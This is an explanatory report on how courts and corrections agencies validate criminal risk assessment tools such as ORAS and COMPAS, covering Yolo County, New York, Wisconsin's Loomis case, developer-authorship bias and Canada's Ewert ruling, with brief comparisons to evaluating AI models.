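# Agencies required to evaluate algorithms they lack the capacity to assess

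## What it takes to check a risk tool

A risk assessment tool is a scoring formula that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, be rearrested or miss a court date. Judges, probation officers and prison staff consult the scores when deciding whom to release before trial, how closely to supervise someone, or how long a sentence should be. Advancing Pretrial's *Pretrial Assessment Tools*, a research summary for courts, cites a 2019 survey in which nearly two-thirds of US jurisdictions used one at the pretrial stage. Laws and court rulings require many agencies that use or oversee these tools to check that the tools are accurate and fair. These agencies often have no statistician, no way to link their files to court and arrest records, and no power to inspect the tool. Governments that must now evaluate advanced AI models face the same problem on a larger scale.

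Yolo County, just west of Sacramento, is an example of the work involved. Its probation department uses a seven-item form from Ohio to score people held in jail before trial. Senate Bill 36, a California statute, requires the department to test the form for accuracy and bias on local people. In October 2023 the department hired RDA Consulting to do so. The firm's *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Study* (2024) started with 1,863 people whom officers had assessed over four years, but had usable outcomes for only 729. The firm rated the tool's overall predictions "excellent," but its figures for new offenses, probably the outcome the public worries about most, are consistent with the tool doing no better than guessing.

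### Seven items, nine points

The form fits on one page. The University of Cincinnati's *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pre-Trial Tool (PAT)* (2014) sets out the items and their points:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age at first arrest | 1 if under 32 |
| Failure-to-appear warrants, past 24 months | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Prior jail terms | 1 if three or more |
| Employment at arrest | 1 if part-time, 2 if none |
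| Residence | 1 if the address changed in the past six months |
| Illegal drug use, past six months | 1 if any |
| Severe drug use problem | 1 if yes |

An officer interviews the defendant for 10 to 15 minutes, checks the answers against official records where possible, and adds up the points. A total of 0 to 2 means low risk, 3 to 5 moderate and 6 to 9 high. The score sheet also lists the share of people at each level who failed in the original Ohio sample, which was 5, 18 and 29 percent. Even this simple form leaves room for error. Someone first arrested at exactly 32 gets no point on the score sheet but one point under the accompanying scoring guide. Only three of Yolo's nine pretrial officers told RDA Consulting they routinely consult the guide when scoring.

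The developers built the form from interviews with 452 defendants in seven Ohio counties, whom they followed for about a year. *The Creation and Validation of the Ohio Risk Assessment System (ORAS)*, by Latessa, Lemke and colleagues, describes how the developers began with more than 100 possible predictors and kept seven that were associated with failure. According to a 2019 factsheet from Stanford Law School, the points do not reflect how strongly each item predicts failure, and the developers set the cut-offs where failure rates visibly changed.

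Most agencies borrow a tool because building one costs too much. Borrowing works only if a formula fitted to one population also works on another, and Latessa and colleagues themselves doubted that any single instrument would work everywhere. This is why agencies are asked to validate a tool locally, which means testing it on data from the place where it is used.

### How a validation works

Validating a tool means comparing its scores with what later happened to the people scored, and checking whether its errors differ between groups. The analyst first has to decide which outcomes count as failures. The Ohio developers counted a missed court date or a new arrest. Yolo's study also counted revocations, where a court ended someone's release for breaking its conditions, such as GPS monitoring rules. Revocations made up 116 of the 229 failures, so about half of the failures in the study were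 of a kind the Ohio developers had left out. The number of revocations also depends partly on how strictly officers supervise.

The next step is to link the records. Yolo's probation department supplied separate files for scores, for release decisions and failures, and for officers' recommendations, which RDA Consulting joined using a person ID. It dropped 103 people for whom it found no release decision within 180 days of the assessment, and another 138 who lacked three months of follow-up. Judges had released 729 of the remaining 1,622.

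A three-month window is short but defensible, because pretrial release in the sample lasted three months on average. Waiting for every case to close would give an analyst fuller outcomes, but the data would be older. Analysts can also miss new offenses by people who leave the state. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 validation studies with 597,665 participants. In 10 of the 16 larger independent studies, the researchers could see new offenses only if the person had stayed in the same state or region.

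With scores and outcomes in one file, the analyst can calculate the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Ohio developers got 0.65 on their own sample. Yolo's study found 0.72 for any failure, 0.72 for missed court dates, 0.67 for revocations and 0.58 for new offenses. The last figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.66, which includes 0.5. It is based on only 40 people with a new offense, while Fazel and colleagues cite guidelines that call for at least 100 outcome events.

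RDA Consulting called 0.58 "fair" because it used a published scale on which "fair" starts at 0.55 and "excellent" at 0.71. Fazel and colleagues avoided such labels because the thresholds vary so much between studies.

AUC measures ranking only. Calibration is the match between predicted and observed rates: of 100 people given a 20 percent risk, about 20 should go on to have the outcome. A tool can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose it gives ten released people these risks of missing court:

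| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 65% | 60% | 50% | 45% | 40% | 25% |
| Missed court | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Pairing each of the two people who missed court with each of the eight who appeared gives 16 pairs. A scored higher than all eight, and C scored higher than all but B. The tool therefore ranked 15 of the 16 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.94. But the predicted risks add up to six missed court dates, and only two occurred, so the tool overstated the risk threefold. Dividing every prediction by three would correct the total without changing the AUC, because the ten people would stay in the same order. A judge who reads "60 percent" next to F's name cannot tell from the AUC that 20 percent would be more accurate.

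Among 17,455 men released from custody, Static-99, a widely used tool for predicting sexual reoffending, predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as the records later showed. Only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed reported calibration, and this figure comes from one of them. Calibration often goes unreported in medicine too. In *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, a review of tools for patients leaving secure hospitals, 41 of 50 studies reported only the AUC. *Risk prediction for individual patients* found that 96 percent of 44 abstracts on two heart-disease scores gave the AUC, but only 22 percent gave figures for calibration.

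Yolo's results show how much a finding about calibration can depend on the outcome chosen. With revocations counted as failures, people labeled low, moderate and high risk failed at rates of 9, 23 and 48 percent, compared with the 5, 18 and 29 percent printed on the Ohio score sheet, so the form appears to understate risk. Without revocations, which the Ohio figures never included, Yolo's rates drop to about 4, 11 and 24 percent, and the form appears to overstate risk. Neither comparison is exact, because Yolo followed people for three months and Ohio for about a year. An agency could honestly report that the tool understates or overstates risk, and readers would need to know how it defined failure to understand why.

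The analyst then repeats all of this by race and gender, which leaves far fewer people in each group. Yolo's 729 people included 120 Black defendants, of whom 23 were low risk, and one of those 23 failed. To get enough people to test whether its pretrial tool was equally accurate across age, sex and race, Indiana pooled 6,919 defendants from 12 counties, which a small county can't do alone.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

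A person who stays in jail until trial cannot miss court or commit a crime in the community, so the outcome the tool was meant to predict does not exist for that person. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as a form of censoring, in which earlier bail decisions hide the outcomes that the tool forecasts. The missing outcomes affect how tools are built as well as how they are tested. According to Stanford Law School, the data behind the Ohio form contain no detained defendants.

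In Yolo, 725 people scored high. Judges released 320 of them, and 153 of those, or 48 percent, failed. The true failure rate among all high scorers could be anywhere from 21 percent, if none of the 405 people who stayed in jail would have failed, to 77 percent, if all of them would have. The 48 percent figure is right for the whole group only if the people who stayed in jail would have failed at the same rate as those released.

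Judges see things that the form leaves out, such as a victim's statement or the details of the charge. If they detain the high scorers who worry them most, the ones they release are a safer group, and the study understates the risk that high scorers pose. In Yolo, 44 percent of the people released were high scorers, as were 45 percent of those not released. Judges there were apparently deciding on grounds other than the score, and a study that has only the score cannot correct for those grounds, even with more years of the same records.

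### What a good AUC leaves open

RDA Consulting found "no detectable biases" by race, based on overlapping confidence intervals for the AUC and a regression in which people with the same score failed at statistically similar rates whatever their race. Both are standard tests. Another test compares false alarm rates, the share of people who did not fail whom the tool had labeled high-risk, and the firm's own tables show a racial gap on this measure. The tool labeled 89 of the 201 White defendants who did not fail high-risk (44 percent), compared with 19 of the 77 Black defendants who did not fail (25 percent). If the true rates were equal, a gap that wide would occur by chance in fewer than one sample in a hundred.

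In this county the tool disadvantaged White defendants, the reverse of the usual worry. RDA Consulting suspected that the scoring of the two drug items was raising their totals. Whether the result is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. It could mean that a given score predicts the same risk for everyone, or that harmless people in each group have the same chance of being labeled risky. Statistics can measure both, but the agency or the legislature must choose between them.

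Accuracy also doesn't establish that using a tool improves decisions, since a judge may ignore the score or follow it where it is wrong. Finding out takes a different kind of study, such as one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly assigned whether the judge at a bail hearing saw the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor tool. Random assignment makes the two sets of cases alike on average, so researchers can estimate the difference in the judges' error rates even though they can't observe what detained people would have done if released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes interim data on 1,891 cases. When judges saw the recommendation, their decisions matched it about 5.6 percentage points more often but were no more accurate. Following the recommendation automatically would have produced worse decisions than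 the judges made, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

The county decided to score every eligible defendant in custody before the trial's final results were available. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that this would begin in January 2020. The summary of the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), is dated four years later. The trial belonged to a series with similar designs. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on another trial in the series, in Utah, where judges make the first release decision from files alone.

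Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared cases just before and just after a large Texas county introduced a tool overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but the effect was gone after two months. Advancing Pretrial is more favorable, citing a long line of research in which formulas predict better than professionals, and a drop of more than 6,000 in New Jersey's pretrial jail population after the state adopted the Public Safety Assessment. But New Jersey also restricted money bail at the time, and its summary acknowledges that most such studies cannot separate the tool's effect from that of other reforms.

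### Doing a study, buying one and judging one

A law that requires an agency to "validate" or "evaluate" a tool may mean that the agency must carry out a study, commission one, or judge one that somebody else has done. Each task calls for a different kind of capacity, meaning the staff, data, access, money and authority needed to do it.

To carry out a study, an agency needs an analyst who can link files and understands how the selective labels problem affects the results. It also needs stored scores, ideally for each item, with an identifier that also appears in jail, court and arrest records. It must have the authority to get those records from organizations it does not control, and it must have enough cases. Many probation departments lack several of these.

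Commissioning takes money and somewhat less expertise, but the agency still has to produce the data and specify the outcome, follow-up period and measures it wants. Otherwise, results from different studies may not be comparable, as happened in Yolo. A different firm validated the same tool in 2021 and found an AUC of 0.59 for missed court dates. The 2024 study found 0.72, which RDA Consulting attributed to officers' growing experience with the form. But the earlier firm had not used a fixed follow-up period, so some or all of the increase may come from the change in method. The county therefore cannot tell whether its tool improved, even though it paid for two studies. RDA Consulting sensibly advised it to ask for the same analyses next time.

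An agency can judge a finished study without linked records, but it needs a reader who will check the tables, access to the underlying counts, and the authority to send the study back or stop using the tool. For example, the article by Latessa and colleagues puts 17 percent of the Ohio sample at high risk in its text but 4 percent in its table. Multiplying each set of shares by the published failure rates shows that the text is correct, because its shares give about 73 failures, the number reported, while the table's give about 57. This check takes five minutes. Even a sound study of a formula will not catch mistakes in the software that runs it. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate traced programming errors in one of the Dutch probation services' tools back to 2018.

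### What to ask of each case

One recurring weakness in the cases that follow is the developer-run study, a validation carried out or paid for by the people who built or sell the tool. Fazel and colleagues found that studies co-authored by developers typically reported higher AUCs, and that many government agencies commission developers to evaluate their own products. The only validations they could find of the wider Ohio system at sentencing and on probation came from its developers.

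A validation is stale when its data, population or version of the tool no longer matches current use. Changes in the law can make it stale. Koepke and Robinson observe in *Danger Ahead* that all fifty states changed their pretrial systems within five years, while the tools kept forecasting from historical data. Events can also make a validation stale. Ventura County Probation's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2022) warns that pandemic rules sent many people home without any assessment, so the people the agency did assess were very likely different from those it would see in normal times.

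Missing data includes outcomes, group labels and records that nobody collected, that analysts cannot link, or that their holders will not share. The hardest case is what detained people would have done if released, because better record-keeping cannot reveal it.

The useful questions about each agency in this history are who did the study, what data it used, how old the data were, who could check the result, and what the agency did afterwards. In Yolo, the county paid an outside firm to do the study, which used data on 729 released people whom officers had assessed between 2020 and 2023. The published tables give counts for each group, so an outsider can redo the arithmetic but not the linking of the files behind it. By the time the study appeared, the department had made a scoring guide for its officers and scheduled refresher training. The firm recommended another validation within three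 years.

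## COMPAS and the reliance on developers' own studies

Yolo County hired a firm to test a form that the firm had no part in building. Agencies that use COMPAS, the best-known commercial risk assessment tool in the United States, have often gone years without such a test on local people. New York published its first statewide study eleven years after it began a pilot. Wisconsin began using the tool statewide in 2012 and does not appear to have published a validation. In the meantime, both states relied on the company that sells COMPAS for much of what they knew about it.

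COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, which had renamed itself Equivant by 2017, sells the software. Staff enter information from a person's criminal file and an interview, and the software returns scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of pretrial failure, any new offense and a violent offense. It also rates needs such as housing and drug treatment. Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the answers.

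An analyst can compare COMPAS scores with outcomes without knowing the formula, so its secrecy is less of an obstacle to validation than it may seem. An agency that uses COMPAS already has the scores, and the difficulty is usually getting the outcomes.

### Eleven years to a study in New York

New York began piloting COMPAS with people on probation in 2001 and did some testing during the pilot, according to ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias*. The state finished introducing the tool in probation departments outside New York City by the end of 2007, but did not publish a full study of it until September 2012.

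*New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (Lansing, 2012) started with 26,315 people who began probation in 2009 and kept the 16,303 who had a suitable assessment on file. The share rearrested over the next two years rose with each score, from 9.1 percent at the lowest to 64.1 percent at the highest. The AUC was 0.71. Lansing also compared predicted with actual rearrest rates, which most validations omit, and found them close overall.

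The study was detailed enough to show that the formula underestimated the risk for people aged 16 to 18 and substantially overestimated it from the mid-forties on. The formula also overestimated the risk for certain people convicted under the vehicle and traffic law. The rearrest rate was 15.9 percent for people convicted under that law and 40.9 percent for people convicted under the penal law. The AUC was 0.68 within each group, so part of the overall 0.71 probably came from telling traffic cases apart from the rest. Lansing promised a correction for the two types of case and wrote that the errors by age "should not reduce confidence in the Recidivism Scale's already proven effectiveness."

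Lansing did not test the violence scale, because the state had changed it in July 2010 and too little time had passed to track arrests. Lansing also did not test whether the scores were equally accurate for Black and White probationers. Lack of capacity is unlikely to explain this second omission, because Lansing worked for the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services, which held the probation records, criminal histories and COMPAS scores in its own databases. Criminal history files normally record race, so the division could probably have repeated the analysis for each group with little extra work.

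The division also had a stake in the findings. Its probation office had developed New York's version of COMPAS with Northpointe, and the division had already required its officers to learn it. The report acknowledges comments from two Northpointe researchers. The division still published unflattering results about age and traffic cases, which is more than many agencies have done.

### A warning in place of a study in Wisconsin

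Before COMPAS, Wisconsin's corrections department used a risk form that it had last validated in 1984, according to the Council of State Governments Justice Center's *Validation of the Wisconsin Department of Corrections Risk Assessment Instrument*, a study the department commissioned some 25 years later. The department chose COMPAS as the replacement in 2010, and by 2012 its staff were using the scores throughout the state, including in the reports that judges read before sentencing.

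One of those reports concerned Eric Loomis. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated Loomis high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision. The sentence was six years of confinement followed by five of supervision. The department had cautioned in the report that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

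Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that nobody could check the accuracy of a secret formula. A defense expert had testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It ruled that judges could consider the scores, but not as the deciding factor in whether a person could live safely in the community.

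The evidence before the justices was thin and contradictory. They noted that Wisconsin, unlike New York and other states, had not completed a validation of COMPAS on its own population. New York's study was favorable, but it covered people on probation and a version of the software that Northpointe had customized for that group. A 2007 review for California's prison department had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study for the same department reported an AUC of 0.70 for general reoffending and a lower figure for violence. The justices said they were "not in a position to evaluate or opine on" the reliability of this research.

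In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required any presentence report with COMPAS scores to warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the tool compares defendants with a national sample and has no completed validation for Wisconsin, that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders too high, and that such tools need constant monitoring. Elsewhere in the opinion, the court also asked for warnings that the scores describe groups rather than individuals and that the developers built the tool for decisions corrections staff make after sentencing. The Harvard Law Review's comment, *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), includes these two in its list of warnings.

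The Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote that jurisdictions "must ensure they have the capacity for maintaining those tools" and for monitoring their accuracy. It set no deadline for a Wisconsin study and allowed courts to use the scores without one. A judge who reads that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin knows to be careful, but can't tell from that warning whether a defendant's score is too high or too low.

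Part of the warning was out of date when the court issued it. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), a notice to staff, announced that from January 25, 2016 the software would compare people with a Wisconsin group instead of Northpointe's national one. By then, officers and county partners had completed more than 250,000 assessments using norms from six other states. The new main norm group contained 76,776 Wisconsin assessments. The department still drew on the vendor's work, since a draft of its analysis, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, builds on a Northpointe report.

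Norming is different from validation, although the notice claimed that norming would increase validity. It sets scores by comparing people's raw totals with those of a norm group, so someone who scores 8 has a higher raw total than roughly 70 percent of the group. About a tenth of people get each score. This would be true even if the raw totals were random numbers, because norming doesn't use data on what people did afterwards.

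In March 2017 Jared Hoy, the department official who had issued the notice, briefed the state's Council on Offender Reentry (2017). According to the minutes, a validation study was under way and would examine race, and the research team was "pursuing arrest data." Five years after the statewide launch, the department had hundreds of thousands of scores but was still trying to get the outcomes to compare them with, while one division in New York had both.

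Hoy also told the council that COMPAS is right about 70 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the validation study. Those figures look like AUCs, which measure how well a tool ranks people by risk, not how often its labels are correct. In New York, COMPAS had an AUC of 0.71, yet 46 percent of the people it labeled high-risk had no new arrest within two years, and 17 percent of those it labeled low-risk were arrested again. A council that takes 0.71 to mean that seven labels in ten are correct will trust the high-risk label more than it should.

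The department still uses COMPAS from intake onward, according to its reentry report for fiscal year 2025. More than ten years after the Loomis decision, the closest thing to a public validation on Wisconsin data seems to be a bachelor's thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024). Loudermilk Bhatia obtained department records on people who entered prison in 2019 and tracked their returns until June 2023. After adjustment for age, race, sentence length and other factors, people rated low-risk were 11 percentage points less likely to return than people rated high-risk, and those rated medium-risk were 4 points less likely.

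This suggests that the ratings carry some information about Wisconsin prisoners, but the thesis can't replace a state study. About 37 percent of the people who returned to prison had no risk level on file from their first admission. The thesis repeats part of the analysis with each person's most recent rating, which is available for nearly everyone, but staff may have made some of those ratings after the person returned to prison. The follow-up also ran through the pandemic. Loudermilk Bhatia recommended regular independent validation, eight years after the justices pointed out that Wisconsin had none.

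### Reporters test the scores by race

ProPublica's reporters examined racial differences in COMPAS's predictions, which New York had left out. They obtained the scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014, then used public records to see who was charged with new crimes within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have been scored as likely to do so. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely to have a low score than Black defendants who did. Of the people COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes, 20 percent did.

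ProPublica's was the first race analysis of COMPAS to attract wide attention, but researchers had studied the question before. Fass, Heilbrun and colleagues (2008), in *The LSI-R and the Compas*, followed 975 men for a year after their release from New Jersey prisons and found the tool's predictive validity inconsistent. The Wisconsin justices cited that study for the point that COMPAS predicts better for White offenders than for Black ones. Broward County's sheriff's office had also commissioned an independent validation from Florida State University. Blomberg and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, reported results by race six years before ProPublica did, but few people outside the county seem to have noticed.

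Northpointe rejected ProPublica's conclusion, arguing that the tool treated Black and White defendants alike because a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalyzed the Broward data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* and sided with the company. They did not work for Northpointe, but they belonged to the same small field, and the people they thank for comments include designers of two competing tools, Edward Latessa of the Ohio system and James Bonta of the Level of Service Inventory. Several groups of academics then showed that both sides' numbers could be right. When one group has a higher rearrest rate, a formula whose scores imply the same chance of rearrest in every group will generally produce unequal false alarm rates.

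Wisconsin officials used this dispute to answer a question about their own state. When a member of the reentry council raised machine bias, Hoy replied that later articles, including Lowenkamp's, had largely debunked the analysis. But both sides were arguing about one Florida county, and only Wisconsin data could show whether the scores of Black defendants in Milwaukee were accurate. Murphy (2017), in *State Justice System Uses Racially Biased Test*, had asked the department about this two months earlier, but its reply did not answer the question.

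Murphy also retells a Wisconsin case from ProPublica's investigation in which the score did change a sentence. Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, had agreed to a plea deal for a year in county jail. The judge saw a high score for violence, rejected the deal and imposed two years in prison. On appeal, the creator of COMPAS, Tim Brennan, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the term to 18 months and said that would probably have been the sentence without the score.

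### How common the pattern is

Three sources give some idea of how often agencies use tools without independent local evidence, and each counts something different.

The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that promoted changes to bail, surveyed jurisdictions in 2019 and found that 45 percent had validation studies. The Media Mobilizing Project, an advocacy group in Philadelphia, quotes the figure without saying how the institute chose its sample. If officials who had a study were more likely to respond, the national share would be lower than 45 percent.

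Two advocacy groups, the Media Mobilizing Project and MediaJustice, ran their own count. Their database, Mapping Pretrial Injustice, covers more than 1,000 counties. As The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration* explains, the organizers interviewed officials at 38 pretrial agencies in depth and questioned 18 more by email, but they had information on validation for only 33 jurisdictions. Independent researchers did not conduct most of the validation studies they found, and many jurisdictions used a tool that nobody had validated on local people.

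The sample is neither large nor random, since it consists of agencies that agreed to talk to organizations critical of risk tools. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because agencies with something to hide might decline an interview, while organizers might pay more attention to places with problems. The result is still believable because roughly two-thirds of the officials said they did not track the tool's effect on their jail population, a task that takes far less skill than validating the tool.

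The main source for prisons, probation and parole is *Risk Assessment Instruments in Correctional Settings* (Desmarais and Singh, 2013), which collected validation studies of 19 tools conducted in the United States. It found only one or two studies for most of the tools, and the developers had frequently conducted them, a finding that ProPublica quoted in its investigation. Because the review is a sample of studies, it cannot show how many agencies had no validation studies. It does show that an agency looking for outside evidence before buying a tool would have found little.

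None of the three counts is good enough to give a precise national rate, but all three show that local validation was far from universal and that developers or the agencies themselves did much of it.

### Whether designers get better results

In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment*, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) combined the results of earlier studies to test whether developers' studies of their own tools gave different results from independent ones. They chose the nine most commonly used tools for judging the risk of violence and searched for studies from 1966 to 2011 that compared ratings with later offending. Only 31 of the 251 eligible studies had published the numbers needed, so they requested data for 164 others and received it for 52. The resulting 83 studies contained 104 separate samples and 30,165 people, of whom 31 percent offended again over an average of four and a half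 years. In 12 samples, an author of the study had also designed the tool, and the other 92 were independent.

For each sample, they calculated a diagnostic odds ratio. Among people who went on to offend, they divided the number whom the tool had rated moderate or high risk by the number it had rated low. They did the same for people who did not offend, then divided the first result by the second. Random guessing would give a ratio of 1, and higher is better. The ratio averaged 6.22 in the designers' samples (95 percent confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in the independent samples (2.45 to 3.88).

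A tool's odds ratio can double without doubling its correct predictions. Suppose a tool rates half of the people who never reoffend as moderate or high risk. With an odds ratio of 3.08, it would also rate 75 percent of the people who do reoffend that way. With 6.22, it would rate 86 percent of them that way. By a standard conversion, the two odds ratios correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.67 and 0.76, which is still a large gap in a field where vendors and critics argue over a few hundredths.

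The difference appeared in every comparison, but it was often too uncertain to rule out chance:

| Samples compared | Designers' odds ratio | Independent odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.22 | 3.08 | 0.02 |
| All, counting translators of a tool as designers | 4.45 | 3.04 | 0.13 |
| Tools that use a fixed formula | 5.38 | 2.56 | 0.11 |
| Tools that guide a clinician's judgment | 8.60 | 5.07 | 0.26 |
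| Journal articles | 6.13 | 3.09 | 0.04 |
| Theses, reports and conference papers | 8.73 | 3.07 | 0.34 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this wide if there were no real difference between designers' and independent researchers' results. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. With only 12 designer samples split into smaller groups, most rows were bound not to reach that threshold. Singh and colleagues concluded that the effect was specific to journal articles. The last row is weak evidence for that conclusion, because only two designer samples came from outside journals and their odds ratio was even higher.

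Two other results count against the finding. When the researchers moved the dividing line so that "moderate" counted as low risk, the effect was no longer clear (p = 0.31). Many agencies reserve their strictest measures for people rated high, so this second test is more relevant to them. When the analysis accounted for offense type, the share of White participants and average age, the p-value rose to 0.08.

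The two sets of samples also covered different mixes of the nine tools, which did not include COMPAS. About a third of the independent samples tested either the Psychopathy Checklist, which its author designed as a measure of personality, or the Level of Service Inventory, and none of the designer samples tested either. A quarter of the designer samples tested a guide for assessing the risk of spousal assault, but only one independent sample did. Some of the gap may therefore reflect which tools researchers studied. No tool had more than three designer studies, so Singh and colleagues could not compare designer and independent results for the same tool.

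They also found that in 25 of the 83 studies, an author had designed or translated the tool being tested and could gain from good results through manual sales, training fees or work as an expert witness. None of the 25 carried a statement of that interest, although six of the 16 journals involved asked for one in their instructions to authors. Some authors may have made a disclosure that the journal did not print, but a probation chief would still not have learned of the interest from the article.

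Earlier reviews had disagreed about whether tools perform better in studies by their own designers. Blair and colleagues found in 2008 that three tools did. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had designed two of the three, reanalyzed the evidence and found no difference. A master's thesis supervised by designers of well-known tools also found none. Both may have been right, but both involved designers, whose possible bias was the question under study.

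The 2022 review of sentencing tools by Fazel, Burghart and colleagues found the same pattern and is the main later support for it. The review covered other tools and newer studies, which makes the pattern more credible. Fazel worked on both reviews, though, so a replication by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

### The case for developers' studies

Developers have good reasons to test their own tools. They know how to score each item, and they hold data from many customers, while a single county may have a few hundred usable cases. Outsiders often have to ask for the records they need. When the nonprofit Center for Court Innovation's *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016) tested the tool in New York City courts, it got criminal histories and rearrest data from the same state division that had done the 2012 study. Without developers' studies, many tools would have no studies at all.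 AI companies are in a similar position when they test their own models.

Designers may also get better results without bias, because they train the raters well and follow the manual. Singh and colleagues found no sign that training or agreement between raters explained the gap, but many studies gave too little detail to tell. Either explanation has much the same consequence for an agency. If a tool reaches an AUC of 0.76 when its designer supervises the scoring and 0.67 when ordinary staff do the scoring, the agency should plan on 0.67.

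The strongest evidence on the developers' side is that independent studies of COMPAS often report accuracy close to the company's figure. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant says that a growing number of these studies confirm an AUC of about 0.70. New York's 0.71 and California's 0.70 fit that claim. The company was responding to a study in which people with little or no criminal justice training predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did. It presented this result as further confirmation of COMPAS's accuracy, though a customer might reasonably ask what the software adds.

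Other results are less favorable. New Jersey's were inconsistent, and a primer for courts that the prosecution cited in the Loomis case gives a range of 0.50 to 0.73 across studies. On balance, Northpointe does not seem to have greatly exaggerated how well COMPAS ranks people by their general risk of rearrest. But a company can report that number honestly and still omit others that a customer needs, such as the error rates for Black defendants, the accuracy of the violence scale, or how well the tool works for a 50-year-old. Independent evaluation helps, but New York's study shows that a public agency can also omit some of these figures, so someone has to request them.

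An agency can start with a developer's study and have someone else repeat it. The jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which uses COMPAS to predict inmate misconduct, had a 2020 validation study by Northpointe. University researchers have since retested the tool on four years of newer data. Their January 2026 draft, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, gives the pandemic, new pretrial detention policies, and a larger share of bookings for felonies as reasons the company's study might no longer hold.

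In Nebraska, by contrast, a 2024 law ordered the prison department to study the risk tools that it, the parole board and the probation office use. The department assigned the study to its own research director, and the report, *Risk Assessment Study* (Welch, 2025), was delivered the following year. This meant that the vendors did not do the evaluation, but the department had to judge tools it had chosen itself.

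## Canada's prison service and the tools it did not test on Indigenous prisoners

The Correctional Service of Canada is better equipped to evaluate risk tools than most agencies that use them. It holds everyone in the country sentenced to two years or more, records what they do in custody, and has its own research branch. Section 24(1) of the *Corrections and Conditional Release Act* (1992) also requires it to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible." In April 2000 a prisoner complained that nobody had shown that its psychological tests worked on Indigenous people. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the service had broken the law by failing to check whether they did.

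### A complaint from 2000

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's three Indigenous groups, along with First Nations and Inuit. Ewert is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, and challenged five tools:

| Tool | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy Checklist-Revised | Diagnosing psychopathy, also used to predict reoffending |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide | Violent reoffending |
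| Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide | Violent reoffending |
| Static-99 | Sexual and violent reoffending |
| Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender | Sexual reoffending, in connection with treatment |

Researchers had developed and tested all five tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. Scores from some of the tools counted in decisions about Ewert's security level, escorted absences and parole.

The service admitted early on that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners. It said it would get an independent opinion, but didn't. In 2005 it closed Ewert's grievance, saying it was reviewing its intake tools. Federal courts rejected Ewert's challenge in 2007 and 2008, partly because the review was still under way. When the case reached trial in 2015, ten years after the service closed the grievance, the judge saw no evidence that it had ever completed the research.

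Ewert won at trial, lost on appeal, and won in part in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018).

### Why a test score is information

The government's lawyers argued that section 24(1) is about record-keeping, so the service must record a score correctly but need not check that the test works. Seven of the nine judges disagreed, because the law covers "any information," and a finding that someone is a psychopath or likely to reoffend is information about that person in the ordinary sense.

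The lawyers also argued that a risk score cannot be accurate or inaccurate, because it only predicts more or less well. The majority replied that the service must then take steps to rely on scores that predict well. The government had defended the tools as more objective than a clinician's opinion, and the majority treated this as another reason to require proof that the tools worked.

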